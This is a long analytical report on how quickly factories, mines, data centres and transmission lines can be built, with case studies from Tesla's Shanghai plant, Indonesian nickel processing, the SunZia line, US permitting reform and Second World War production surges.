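Tesla signed an agreement with Shanghai's government in July 2018 and acquired the right to use the land in October. Preparatory work on the 86-hectare site began in December, according to The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Shanghai "Gigafactory" Revealed*. Tesla broke ground on 7 January 2019. CleanTechnica (2019) reported that by late April the outside of the main building was almost complete, but the inside was not.

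On 17 October China's industry ministry approved Tesla as a car manufacturer. InsideEVs' *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress October 18, 2019* (2019) describes a factory with a working high-voltage substation and another building still under construction. The following week, Tesla said in an investor update, quoted by Good Morning America, that it was already making complete cars on a trial basis. It delivered the first cars on 30 December, just under 12 months after groundbreaking.

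People often say that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, or that it took about eight months to get from groundbreaking to trial cars. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* gives 168 *working* days from permits to a finished plant, and the Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) ends the count at the final electrical work. At five days a week, 168 working days is about 34 weeks, or nearly eight months, so the two figures roughly agree. Counting from groundbreaking, that period ends in late August, or in September after allowing for public holidays. Tesla may have built its first trial cars around then, but it didn't report them until October, nine and a half months after groundbreaking.

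Tesla already knew how to build the Model 3. Its California factory had aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 and reached that rate six months late, after long trouble with automated equipment. The Shanghai line was simpler and cost about 65% less. At first, only about 30% of the parts came from Chinese suppliers, so the factory could open before a full local supply chain existed. Shanghai officials issued permits quickly, state-owned banks lent much of the money, and China had just dropped its rule that foreign carmakers needed a local partner.

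Tesla took longer to build its factories in Texas (21 months) and near Berlin (about two years) than the one in Shanghai, although it built those two during the pandemic and introduced new production methods at them. Tesla's own speed therefore can't fully explain how quickly it built the Shanghai factory, and local conditions probably saved at least several months.

Production took longer to build up. *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024) dates the millionth car to August 2022, 32 months after the first deliveries. The second and third million took about 13 months each. The pandemic caused some of the early slowness by closing the factory a month after deliveries began, and Tesla later added production lines, so the 32 months don't reflect ramp-up alone.

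### Nickel plants in Indonesia

Chinese companies have repeatedly built Indonesian nickel plants nearly as quickly. Indonesia produced less than 7% of the world's nickel in 2015 and about 47% in 2022, according to Durrant's *The Rise and Rise of Indonesian HPAL*. The country now produces around two-thirds, according to S&P Global's *Ramp-up of Nickel Industries' new HPAL plant supported by sulfur stocks* (2026).

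Most of this growth came from electric furnaces. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, so foreign buyers had to process it there. The Assay reports that Tsingshan, a Chinese steelmaker, has built two industrial parks and more than 100 furnace lines. Each line heats ore in a rotating kiln, then melts it in an electric furnace to make nickel pig iron, an alloy used to make stainless steel. The parks have their own ports and coal-fired power plants, so a new line doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Its builders have often just finished a similar line.

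High-pressure acid leaching is much harder. It extracts nickel for batteries from low-grade ore by mixing the ore with hot sulphuric acid in a pressurised vessel. The acid corrodes pipes and valves, minerals build up inside them, and a fault at one stage can stop the whole plant. Durrant, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, reports that Western plants took an average of five years to reach their planned output and cost nearly $100,000 per tonne of annual capacity. The first Indonesian plants took about a year and cost $30,000 to $35,000 per tonne.

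The one-year ramp-up in Indonesia depended on experience from an earlier Chinese plant, Ramu in Papua New Guinea, which took six years to reach its planned output. Ramu's designers reused much of its process for a plant that the Chinese company Lygend built on the Indonesian island of Obi. According to the newsletter csloh, hundreds of Chinese engineers and technicians gained experience at Ramu.

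Even these plants opened later than their owners had promised. In October 2018 a group including Tsingshan announced a $700 million acid plant that would start working in 2019, but it was still being commissioned in 2022. Lygend began trial production in 2021, a year behind schedule, according to *Lygend starts trial production at Indonesian nickel project*. Durrant blames some of the delays on the pandemic and on Indonesia's refusal to let companies dump waste in the deep sea.

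Newer projects have aimed for about 18 months. PT Sulawesi Nickel Cobalt began building a $1.8 billion plant beside an existing one in January 2025 and expected to start commissioning within about 18 months, according to BCInsight (2025). SMM's *SLNC Installs First Autoclave at US$1.8 Billion HPAL Nickel Project in Indonesia* (2025) reported that the company had installed its first autoclave by December.

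The Pomalaa plant, in a newer industrial park, has taken longer. Its owners broke ground in November 2022 and expected to finish at the end of 2025, according to Mining Weekly's *Vale Indonesia expects to complete nickel HPAL plant by 2025*. They did not install the first autoclave until December 2025. Project Blue's *PT KNI delivers first autoclave at Indonesian HPAL project* dates the start of work to September 2025. Counting from that date would wrongly place Pomalaa among the fastest plants instead of the slower ones.

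The industry has seriously harmed people and the environment. In December 2023, a furnace explosion during repairs at a Tsingshan smelter in Morowali killed 21 workers. Earlier that year, a protest over safety and pay at another company's smelter nearby turned into a riot in which two workers died. Miners have cleared large areas of forest, and the parks' coal plants pollute the air of nearby villages.

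Durrant estimated that if Indonesia's acid plants produced 831,000 tonnes of nickel a year, they would also produce 133 million tonnes of waste, or 160 tonnes for each tonne of nickel. The waste is difficult to store safely on Sulawesi, where most of the plants are, because the island has steep land, heavy rain and earthquakes. In March 2025 a landslide at a waste site in Morowali killed three workers.

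Nobody has measured how much time weak safety and environmental rules saved. The ban on deep-sea dumping delayed some plants, so stricter rules would probably have delayed them further. But poor safety can't explain why the acid plants reached full output in one year instead of five. Reaching full output depends on the equipment working reliably, which the lessons from Ramu explain better.

### AI data centres

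A data centre contains rows of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Like a solar farm, it consists of repeated sections that the owner can start using one at a time. The computers arrive finished, so the builder doesn't have to get a new manufacturing process to work.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation. Earlier in 2026, GlobeSt (2026) reported the same research group's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) writes that the building shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets. She reports that the average wait for power is four years.

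Epoch AI measures construction time from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun to the first sign that the site is using electricity. If there is no visible sign, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Some of the recorded times are therefore partly assumptions. Epoch also records when a site reaches 1 GW, which can be much later. Elon Musk's company xAI was aiming to reach 1 GW within 12 months at Colossus 2, which it built in Memphis, according to Quartz (2026).

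Data centre construction seems to be getting faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, covers 138 US projects due to open in 2025. The median build time was five months shorter than in SynMax's older data, and large sites took no longer than small ones. SynMax credits standard designs and prefabricated power equipment.

At the fastest site, Meta started clearing land in April 2025, had structures up eight weeks later and installed computers in large tents before the permanent walls were ready. But overall, Meta's 11 projects took longer than the industry average, so the tents probably explain this site's speed better than Meta's general management does.

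These times apply only to projects that start. SynMax reports that developers had planned to open nearly 600 data centres in 2026, with more than 30 GW of capacity, but by April it expected only about 200 to open, with around 10 GW. The data company Sightline Climate estimates that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

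SemiAnalysis, a research firm, disputes claims that half of the US data centres due in 2026 are delayed. It argues that these claims include speculative announcements and rely on poor estimates of how long construction takes, though it agrees that some projects are late. Much of the disagreement is about which announcements to count. Projects whose developers never had the land, money or power are of little use in estimating how fast data centres can be built.

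### Converting a factory instead of building one

Where new construction is slow, a company can often start production sooner by converting a factory it already owns. Ford, for example, planned to convert its petrol-car plant in Louisville to electric vehicles (Schreiner, 2025, *Ford's new EV strategy includes nearly $2 billion investment in Kentucky factory*). InsideEVs reported that the last working day before the conversion was due to be 17 December 2025. Electrek reported that a local union leader expected the work to take at least 10 months and to put about 2,300 people temporarily out of work.

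Ford announced in August 2026 that it had finished converting its Louisville plant in less than a year, then said the same day that the work was still underway. *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* (Kothari, 2026) reports that crews had removed 25,000 tons of old equipment and poured 230,000 square feet of concrete. Ford expected the plant's first prototypes in the first quarter of 2027. An estimate of eight to ten months therefore covers most of the retooling, but the gap between the last petrol car and the first electric prototype is more like 12 to 15 months.

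Ford didn't need to find a site, put up a main building, obtain a large new grid connection or recruit a whole workforce. It could also design the truck and order machinery while the old line was still running. In Tennessee, Ford announced a new factory in 2021 that would make electric trucks from 2025, but it now plans to make petrol trucks there from 2029. Most of that delay was caused by weak demand for electric trucks rather than slow construction. However, the longer a project takes, the more time the market has to change.

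A factory makes nothing while it is being converted, and the conversion replaces capacity instead of adding to it. Conversion isn't always faster than building a new factory, either. Tesla delivered its first Shanghai cars within 12 months of breaking ground on an empty site, which is no longer than Ford needs to get from its last petrol car to a prototype. Conversion saves the most time where a new plant would take three years or more, which is one reason governments have relied on it in wartime.

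### From first output to full output

An owner can lose more production to a slow ramp-up than to slow construction. If output rises steadily from zero to the planned rate over R years, the plant loses R/2 years of full production. A five-year ramp-up, the average for Western acid plants, loses two and a half years, compared with half a year for a one-year ramp-up. That two-year difference is longer than the 18 months Chinese companies now allow for building such a plant.

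Some ramp-ups are now even shorter. Nickel Industries, a part-owner of a new acid plant in Indonesia, expected its first product in July 2026 and full output by October, according to S&P Global. The company's managing director said that an older plant, designed for 60,000 tonnes a year, was producing 80,000. These are an owner's figures, but they suggest that engineers can exceed a plant's design rate once they understand the process well.

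Battery factories are especially hard to ramp up because small losses multiply:

good output = line speed × share of time running × share of cells that pass.

The assembly lines at Ford's Michigan factory can make 40 cells a minute, according to Ford (2026). If they ran without a break, they would make 21 million cells a year. If they ran half the time and 70% of the cells passed inspection (both figures are invented), the factory would produce 7.4 million good cells a year, or 35% of the maximum.

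Mistakes can also take a long time to find. Manufacturers store new cells for days or weeks to see whether they lose charge or develop other faults. At full speed, Ford's lines would make 57,600 cells a day, so a fault that appears only after ten days could affect more than half a million cells. Running the lines more slowly limits the waste but delays the ramp-up.

Northvolt, a Swedish company that hoped to become Europe's main battery maker, never solved these problems. It produced its first cell in Skellefteå in December 2021 and planned to make 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year there, but in 2023 it made less than 1% of that. It had trouble with its machinery, employed too few experienced staff and planned factories in several countries at once. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

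## How much of the delay is permitting?

US agencies take a median of just over two years to review projects that need a full environmental study, and a lawsuit can add a year or more. Permits are usually the main cause of delay for long transmission lines. For mines and power plants, they are one cause among several. A company that gets its permit sooner may wait longer for money or equipment.

### What a major permit requires

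Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, US agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it, fund it or let it use federal land. Most reviews are short. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), about 99% don't require an environmental impact statement, the full study for projects with significant effects. The remaining 1% includes many of the largest mines, pipelines and power lines.

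The agency opens the process with a public notice of intent. In the next step, scoping, it asks other agencies, tribes and local people which effects and alternatives to study. Biologists, archaeologists and engineers then do the field studies. Extra staff can't always speed these up. If a team has to count nesting birds and misses the spring, it waits until the next spring.

The agency then publishes a draft and takes public comments, usually for 45 days or more. It responds to them in the final statement, sometimes after more fieldwork. At least 30 days later, it can issue a record of decision, which approves the project, attaches conditions or rejects it. The median gap between the final statement and the record of decision is 2.8 months.

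NEPA requires agencies to study a project's harms but not to prevent them, so opponents sue, arguing that the study missed something. Other laws protect water, endangered species and historic sites, and states and counties require their own permits, so a company with a finished impact statement can't always start work.

### How long the reviews take

The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the notice of intent, down from 3.6 years in 2019, and 41% took two years or less, up from 24%. A few reviews take much longer. From 2021 to 2024, the median time from notice to record of decision was 2.5 years, but the mean was 3.8 years, and 15 of the 1,903 statements since 2010 took 13 to 14 years.

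These figures leave out the studies a company does before the agency publishes its notice, but they include any months when work stopped because the company changed its design or the agency had no staff available. Agencies have not consistently recorded such pauses, so nobody can divide the 2.2 years into queue time and process time.

The Council on Environmental Quality also groups reviews by the year they finished, which can mislead, as it does with mines. The council suggests tracking reviews from the year they began instead, but has not yet done so.

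In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for a full environmental impact statement. The shorter environmental assessment is limited to one year and 75 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. Agencies can extend the deadlines. Most of the statements they finished in 2024 had taken more than two years, though many had begun before the law changed.

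### How often do opponents sue?

Defenders and critics of NEPA quote very different litigation rates. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2019) reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from a 13-year period and found that opponents challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours permitting reform, objects that this average includes a huge number of minor decisions.

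Both can be right. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases and finds that full impact statements make up 1% of reviews but 37% of district court rulings. If the same was true of Ruple and Race's cases, the share of impact statements that ended up in court was about

0.37 × (1/450) / 0.01 = 8%,

compared with one in 700 for all other reviews. The two studies cover different years and courts, so this is only a rough estimate.

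The rate of lawsuits is far higher for renewable energy. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found that half of the large wind projects and nearly a third of the large solar projects that completed a full environmental impact statement were challenged in court, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

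The median court case in the Breakthrough Institute's data lasted one year and seven months, and 7% lasted more than six years. For energy projects, the median time from final approval to the last court decision was three years. Opponents mostly lost, and only 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its work.

A company can keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it, although its lenders may hold back. Comparing projects with and without lawsuits therefore measures delay better than counting time in court. Joule Post reports that wind and solar projects took 53 months to start operating if opponents sued and 38 months if they didn't. Half of the wind projects with a full statement went to court, so the 15-month gap adds an average of seven and a half months across all of them. For solar projects the average is about five months. These averages are probably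 too high, because opponents tend to pick large, contested projects that would have been slow anyway.

Ruple and Race also found that agencies that spent longer on an impact statement were less likely to be sued over it. Careful work may make a review harder to challenge, in which case a lawsuit could cancel out the months an agency saved by rushing.

### SunZia: 18 years for 550 miles

Permits take longest for transmission lines because a line crosses many owners' land and any one of them can hold up the whole route. SunZia, a 550-mile line, carries wind power from central New Mexico to Arizona, and most of that power continues to California. In June 2008 the developer applied to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, and hoped to open the line in 2013. The Miami Herald reported the completion of the line and its wind farm in June 2026.

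| Stage | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First federal review | June 2008 to January 2015 | 6.6 |
| From approval to right-of-way agreement | January 2015 to September 2016 | 1.6 |
| New route, state approval, second federal review, customers | September 2016 to September 2023 | 7.0 |
| Construction and testing | September 2023 to June 2026 | 2.8 |
| Total | | 18.0 |

The dates of the first approval and the right-of-way agreement come from WECC, the body that oversees the reliability of the western grid.

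The first review of SunZia was slow partly because the Defense Department was worried about missile testing at its White Sands range. Senator Heinrich's office says he worked to mediate between the department and the land bureau from 2009 to 2012. SunZia was one of six lines on a federal priority list, according to the Interior Department. Officials could meet sooner because of the list, but they still had to decide whether a power line should run near a missile range.

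For the next seven years, the developer had a federal approval and a signed right-of-way agreement but didn't build. New Mexico's regulators rejected its application in 2018. The developer changed the route and needed a second federal approval, which it received in May 2023. Inside Climate News' *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Receives Final Federal Approval* put the wait by then at more than 15 years.

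The project was also short of customers. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that same month that Pattern Energy, by then the owner, had just signed long-term contracts with Shell and the University of California. Buyers rarely commit to a line without a permit, and lenders rarely finance one without buyers, so it is impossible to say how many of the seven years each problem caused. The National Association of Manufacturers' *SunZia Starts Producing Electricity, Breaks Records* doesn't separate the causes, referring only to 17 years of "permitting and planning".

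Two tribes and two conservation groups sued in 2024 over the line's path through Arizona's San Pedro Valley. A lower court dismissed their case, but an appeals court revived it in 2025. No court stopped construction, and Pattern finished the line while the case continued.

### Faster lines in China and Texas

China builds much longer lines in much less time. Its 3,300 km line from Changji in the far west to Guquan in the east is almost four times the length of SunZia. The government approved it in December 2015, and it began operating in September 2019. Builders started the 2,260 km line from Hami to Chongqing in August 2023 and finished it in under two years. China had 38 of these ultra-high-voltage lines in 2024, according to NS Energy. Over the past decade it built more than 500,000 km of transmission lines of all kinds, while all the advanced economies together built about 130,000 km.

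Faster construction explains little of why Chinese lines take less time than SunZia did. If Pattern had built its line in one year instead of 2.8, the project would still have taken more than 16 years. But Chinese figures usually start at the central government's approval, after the state grid company has studied and chosen a route, so they leave out some work that the SunZia figure includes. The grid company also has guaranteed finance, and people who live along the route have little chance of stopping the line in court.

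Texas is a closer comparison. In 2008, the year SunZia applied, the state's regulators approved a plan for about 3,600 miles of circuits to bring wind power from west Texas to its cities. Builders finished them by early 2014. Almost all the land was private, and one state commission approved the routes, so the companies avoided most of the federal process. But Texas also made every electricity customer share the cost, which gave the builders a secure income before they started. SunZia's owners had neither advantage, and the comparison can't show which one mattered more.

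IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid*, which draws on a 2024 industry survey, reaches a firmer conclusion. According to NS Energy, it found that permitting remains the primary cause of delay in transmission projects, particularly in advanced economies, though equipment shortages have also become a serious limit. Companies that build lines have an interest in blaming permits, but the finding fits SunZia, where the first federal review alone took more than twice as long as construction.

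### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US Supreme Court narrowed environmental reviews under NEPA in May 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil from Utah, it ruled that the government did not have to study the effects of drilling or refining the oil. It also told judges to defer to agencies on how detailed a study should be. The National Law Review describes federal guidance that applies the ruling to other projects and lets applicants pay for a faster review.

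The ruling lets agencies write shorter studies with less fear of losing in court. They already won most cases, so it will save more time if it leads them to write less cautiously than if it only changes verdicts. The official data on durations end in 2024, too early to show any effect.

In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects that allow about 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for a full environmental impact statement. The following month it used them to approve Velvet-Wood, an old uranium mine in Utah, after a two-week review. The mill that was to process the mine's ore had not run since 1982, and the faster review did not bring it any closer to reopening.

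Congress went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The law sets a two-year target for major reviews and limits when the government can revoke a permit (Gardner, *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting bill into law*, 2026). It also expands federal power to approve large transmission lines (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026), which might have helped SunZia in New Mexico. Mining companies get a simpler way to put supporting facilities on federal land (Institute for Progress, *How the Permitting Deal Works*, 2026).

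The two-year target will probably change little, because a two-year deadline already existed. Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a review instead of up to six years, but this will probably also have less effect than the size of the cut suggests. The Breakthrough Institute found that the typical project faced its first challenge less than six months after approval, so many opponents would already have met the new deadline, and others will only have to file sooner.

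The more important change, according to Joule Post, is that a court that finds a review flawed can now only send it back to the agency for correction, and construction may continue in the meantime. That could remove much of the delay that lawsuits cause, if lenders are willing to finance a project that is still in court. But a court could also find a serious error after builders have cleared the forest or diverted the stream.

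Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so any effect on review times will take years to measure. They may also lack the staff to work faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to pay for more agency staff if it wants good permitting. The improvement between 2019 and 2024 partly supports this, because it came before the reforms of 2025 and 2026, and the Council on Environmental Quality expected further gains partly from money the government had spent on permitting.

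The European Union limits permitting to 27 months for the mines it designates as strategic and 15 months for processing plants. These limits exclude the time a company spends preparing its environmental report, so a project can meet them and still take much longer. Britain's Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, removes a compulsory round of consultation before companies apply to build major projects. The government forecasts that this will save up to a year.

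### Are permits the real cause?

Many companies don't start building soon after they get a permit, so permits are not the main obstacle everywhere. The US nuclear regulator licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and only two, both at Vogtle, have opened. The owners of two others stopped partway through construction. Construction of the remaining ten never began, mostly because gas was cheap and Vogtle's costs kept rising. Nearly half of the approved mines in British Columbia had never opened, mainly for economic reasons.

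A slow permit can still ruin a project's finances, so these cases don't prove that permits are harmless. If a hypothetical company spends $50 million on studies and land and pays 10% interest, a four-year wait adds about $23 million to its costs. If prices fall during the wait, the company may cancel the project and blame the market, even though a faster permit would have avoided the cancellation.

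The America First Policy Institute's *Building Energy Dominance* cites a March 2026 estimate, by the manufacturers' association and a partner, that permitting delays cost US manufacturers at least $7.9 billion a year. That is only about 0.3% of the roughly $3 trillion that manufacturing adds to the US economy each year. The institute complains most about repeated paperwork and duplicate requests from different agencies, which the government could cut without weakening any environmental standard.

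Environmental groups reply that the reviews prevent irreversible damage. In its *Q&A* (2026), NRDC, which often sues over such projects, welcomed the new law's transmission measures but called the package the most significant weakening of federal environmental laws in more than half a century. Geman reports that critics also object to a smaller role for Native American tribes in reviews of historic sites. The deaths and pollution at Indonesia's nickel plants show that weak rules can harm people, although they don't show how much of the American process is necessary.

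Reviews can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. In 2013 a conservation group sued over a Forest Service plan to thin about 7,000 acres of forest in California, arguing that it threatened the northern spotted owl. The courts did not finally rule in the agency's favour until 2019. The next year, before the thinning had properly begun, the largest wildfire in the state's history burned the whole site. The Breakthrough Institute admits that nobody can tell how much difference the thinning would have made.

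Another common defence of the permitting process is that companies cause delays themselves by submitting poor applications or changing their plans. The Council on Environmental Quality lists applicants among the possible causes of pauses, along with agencies, Congress and public controversy, but has no data on how often each is responsible. This lack of data is the biggest gap in the evidence on both sides, because a two-year review could be either two years of necessary work or six months of work and a long wait for missing documents.

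### How much time could faster permits save?

How much of the delay is due to permitting depends on what else the project is waiting for. The table covers a scenario in which governments halve the review time, using durations from individual cases and from the medians and averages for each type of project.

| Project | Time for the permit | What else holds it up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long transmission line (SunZia's first review) | 6.6 years | Customers, other permits | Up to 3.3 years |
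| US metal mine with a full impact statement | 4 years | Finance, metal prices | Up to 2 years |
| Wind farm with a full impact statement | 2.2 years | Grid connection, about 5 years from request to operation | Little or none |
| Gas plant reserving a large turbine now | 1 year (assumed) | Turbine, due in 2031 | None |

The clearest result is that halving the permit time would not finish the gas plant any sooner. If the permit takes a year and the crew then needs 18 months to prepare the site, the site will be ready in mid-2029, about two years before the turbine arrives. The result for the wind farm is less certain, because a developer may delay paying for grid upgrades until the environmental review is finished.

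Even the time savings for mines and lines could disappear if every project got its permit faster. In an invented example, transformer makers deliver 40 units a year and receive 40 orders a year, each placed on the day the customer's permit arrives. If a reform shortens every permit wait by six months, 20 orders arrive early and the backlog grows by 20. At 40 deliveries a year, those orders add half a year to the wait for a transformer, so every owner gets a permit six months sooner but receives the transformer on the same day as before. A single company with a faster permit can still gain time by moving ahead in the queue, but speeding up every permit saves no time overall until manufacturers increase their output.

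Faster permits are more useful in the long run because they let companies respond sooner when conditions change. The owner of an approved copper mine can start building as soon as the copper price rises and produce metal in two or three years. An owner who still needs a four-year review will take six or seven years, and by then the price may have fallen again. A country can prepare for a future shortage by approving more mines than it needs now, as long as the permits don't expire before they are needed.

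## How fast has industry expanded in wars and other emergencies?

The fastest American war industries of the 1940s doubled their output every five to eight months, but their first new plants usually took about a year or more to open. Makers of artillery shells in Europe and the United States have together doubled output about every 16 months since 2022. The United States alone has taken about three years to double its output.

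### Six wartime surges

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, collects six cases in which a war suddenly raised demand and compares the growth in yearly output before and after each shock. If output multiplies by m each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln m months, so output that grows 2.8-fold a year doubles about every eight months.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
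|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | no growth | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months |

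Denain and Rivière conclude that such shocks raise the yearly multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out rubber, where the factor was 4.65, and drones, where it was 1.2.

The drone figure of 1.32 is surprisingly low. Multiplying output by 1.32 each year would only slightly more than double it in three years, but production of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, rose from a few workshops to more than 2 million a year. The figure probably includes many drones that manufacturers were already making for other uses.

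The range implies doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for established products such as robotic arms. For humanoid robots, it implies production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, assuming production is 200,000 a year when demand jumps at the end of 2027. To reach 30 million, output would have to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, which is faster than in any of the six wartime cases.

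### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière made a second estimate from the factories and parts that robot makers would need. They think a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, although 10 to 12 months is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant would take six to ten months. The Chinese estimate may be slightly optimistic, because it relies on the uncertain eight-month figure for trial production at Tesla's Shanghai factory.

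Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Manufacturers would need roughly 40,000 workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These estimates assume that factories become far more productive. The American company Agility makes at most 500 robots a year in a plant that the study assumes could make 6,000. Car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot as the study assumes for robots, so the assumption is reasonable for a mature industry.

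The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are reducers, precision gears that slow a motor down and increase its turning force. Each robot needs 20 to 40. The world makes about 3 million a year of the planetary type, which robots use in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. At six planetary reducers per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025. The real limit is lower because other machines use reducers too. But reducer makers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip factories, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise their output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

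The table gives their estimates of yearly production rates at the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable in 2030 | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | over 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

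The humanoid estimates are lower and more believable than those from the wartime comparison because much of 2028 would be spent building factories. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out superintelligent AI and mostly set aside robots that build more robots, which they expect would shorten these times after the first few waves of production.

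### Rubber, ships and bombers

An average growth rate doesn't show how long it took to produce the first output, which is easier to see in individual programmes. The ship figures in the table cover all US merchant ships and are in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry.

| Programme | Starting event | First output | Wait | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | Government orders for plants, May 1941 | April 1942 | 11 months | 22,000 tons in 1942, 232,000 in 1943, about 750,000 in 1944 |
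| Liberty ships | Announcement, January 1941 | December 1941 | 12 months | 1 million tons in 1941, 8 million in 1942, 19 million in 1943 |
| Willow Run bomber plant | Site clearing, March 1941 | September 1942 | 18 months | One bomber an hour by 1944 |

Japan's entry into the war in December 1941 cut off more than 90% of America's natural rubber imports. According to the official history *Full Tide of War*, the country had or expected 631,000 tons for the 18 months from July 1942, but needed 842,000 even without making any tyres for private cars. Synthetic rubber had to fill the gap of 211,000 tons. The government planned to make 516,000 tons in 1943 and made less than half of that, which barely covered the gap. It also rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to save tyres.

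The first rubber plants were small. A full-size plant at Institute, West Virginia, took about a year to build and produced its first rubber in March 1943. National output therefore rose less than threefold in 1942, then tenfold in 1943 as the full-size plants opened, and threefold in 1944. The multiple of 4.65 averages very different years, so it would be a poor guide to the first year of a similar programme.

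The Liberty ships were simple cargo ships based on a British design. Shipbuilders gave them old-fashioned piston steam engines because the navy needed the available turbines. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took eight months from laying the keel to delivery. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. In November 1942 one yard set a record by launching a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but workers had already done much of the work by assembling large sections.

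Faster building also increased capacity, because each launch freed a slipway for the next ship. A slipway can launch about 2.4 ships a year if each takes 150 days to build, and 12 if each takes 30. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, attribute most of the rise in shipyard productivity to long production runs, which let workers use standard templates. Productivity had fallen at first because new workers had to learn the job. The fast welded construction also caused many hulls to crack and a few ships to break in two.

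Ford built the Willow Run plant in Michigan to make B-24 bombers on an assembly line. It finished its first complete bomber about 18 months after clearing the site. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the plant was making one every hour by 1944. Reaching that rate after the first bomber therefore took about as long as building the plant and finishing that bomber. Ford had to train thousands of people who had never built aircraft, house them in a rural area and remake tools when the design changed.

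Total US munitions production followed a similar path, rising in constant prices from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $8.5 billion in 1941, $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944, according to the War Production Board figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce. Output nearly quadrupled in 1942 but grew by only 9% in 1944, when the government was already cutting many orders.

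### The feasibility dispute of 1942

After Pearl Harbor, the American armed services ordered more than the economy could produce. In January 1942, the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, found that their plans for the year totaled about $60 billion. It estimated that industry could produce at most $40 billion. By October, the plans for 1943 had reached $115 billion, about $45 billion more than industry could produce.

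The economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan argued for cutting the military's plans. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how they used national accounts and labour statistics to test those plans. In simplified form, the test starts with everything the country could produce if nearly everyone had a job, then subtracts what civilians need and what it takes to keep farms, railways and factories running. The rest is the most the military can have, however much money Congress votes.

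Ordering too much can reduce the number of finished weapons. Suppose a country has 1,200 tonnes of steel, and each tank needs 10 tonnes for its hull and 10 for its other parts (the numbers are invented). That is enough steel for 60 tanks. But if the hull makers have orders for 100 hulls and buy their steel first, only 200 tonnes are left. That is enough to make the other parts for just 20 tanks, leaving 80 hulls without them.

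In 1942, officials found that some shipyards held steel their builders could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. Scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines closed briefly because materials had run out.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply organisation, reacted furiously to the economists' report. High targets can encourage factories to try harder, and industry did exceed the economists' estimate for 1942 by about 10%, but output was still far below $60 billion. In November the army cut its supply programme for 1942 to $31 billion, half of what it had planned in February and close to what it received.

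### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

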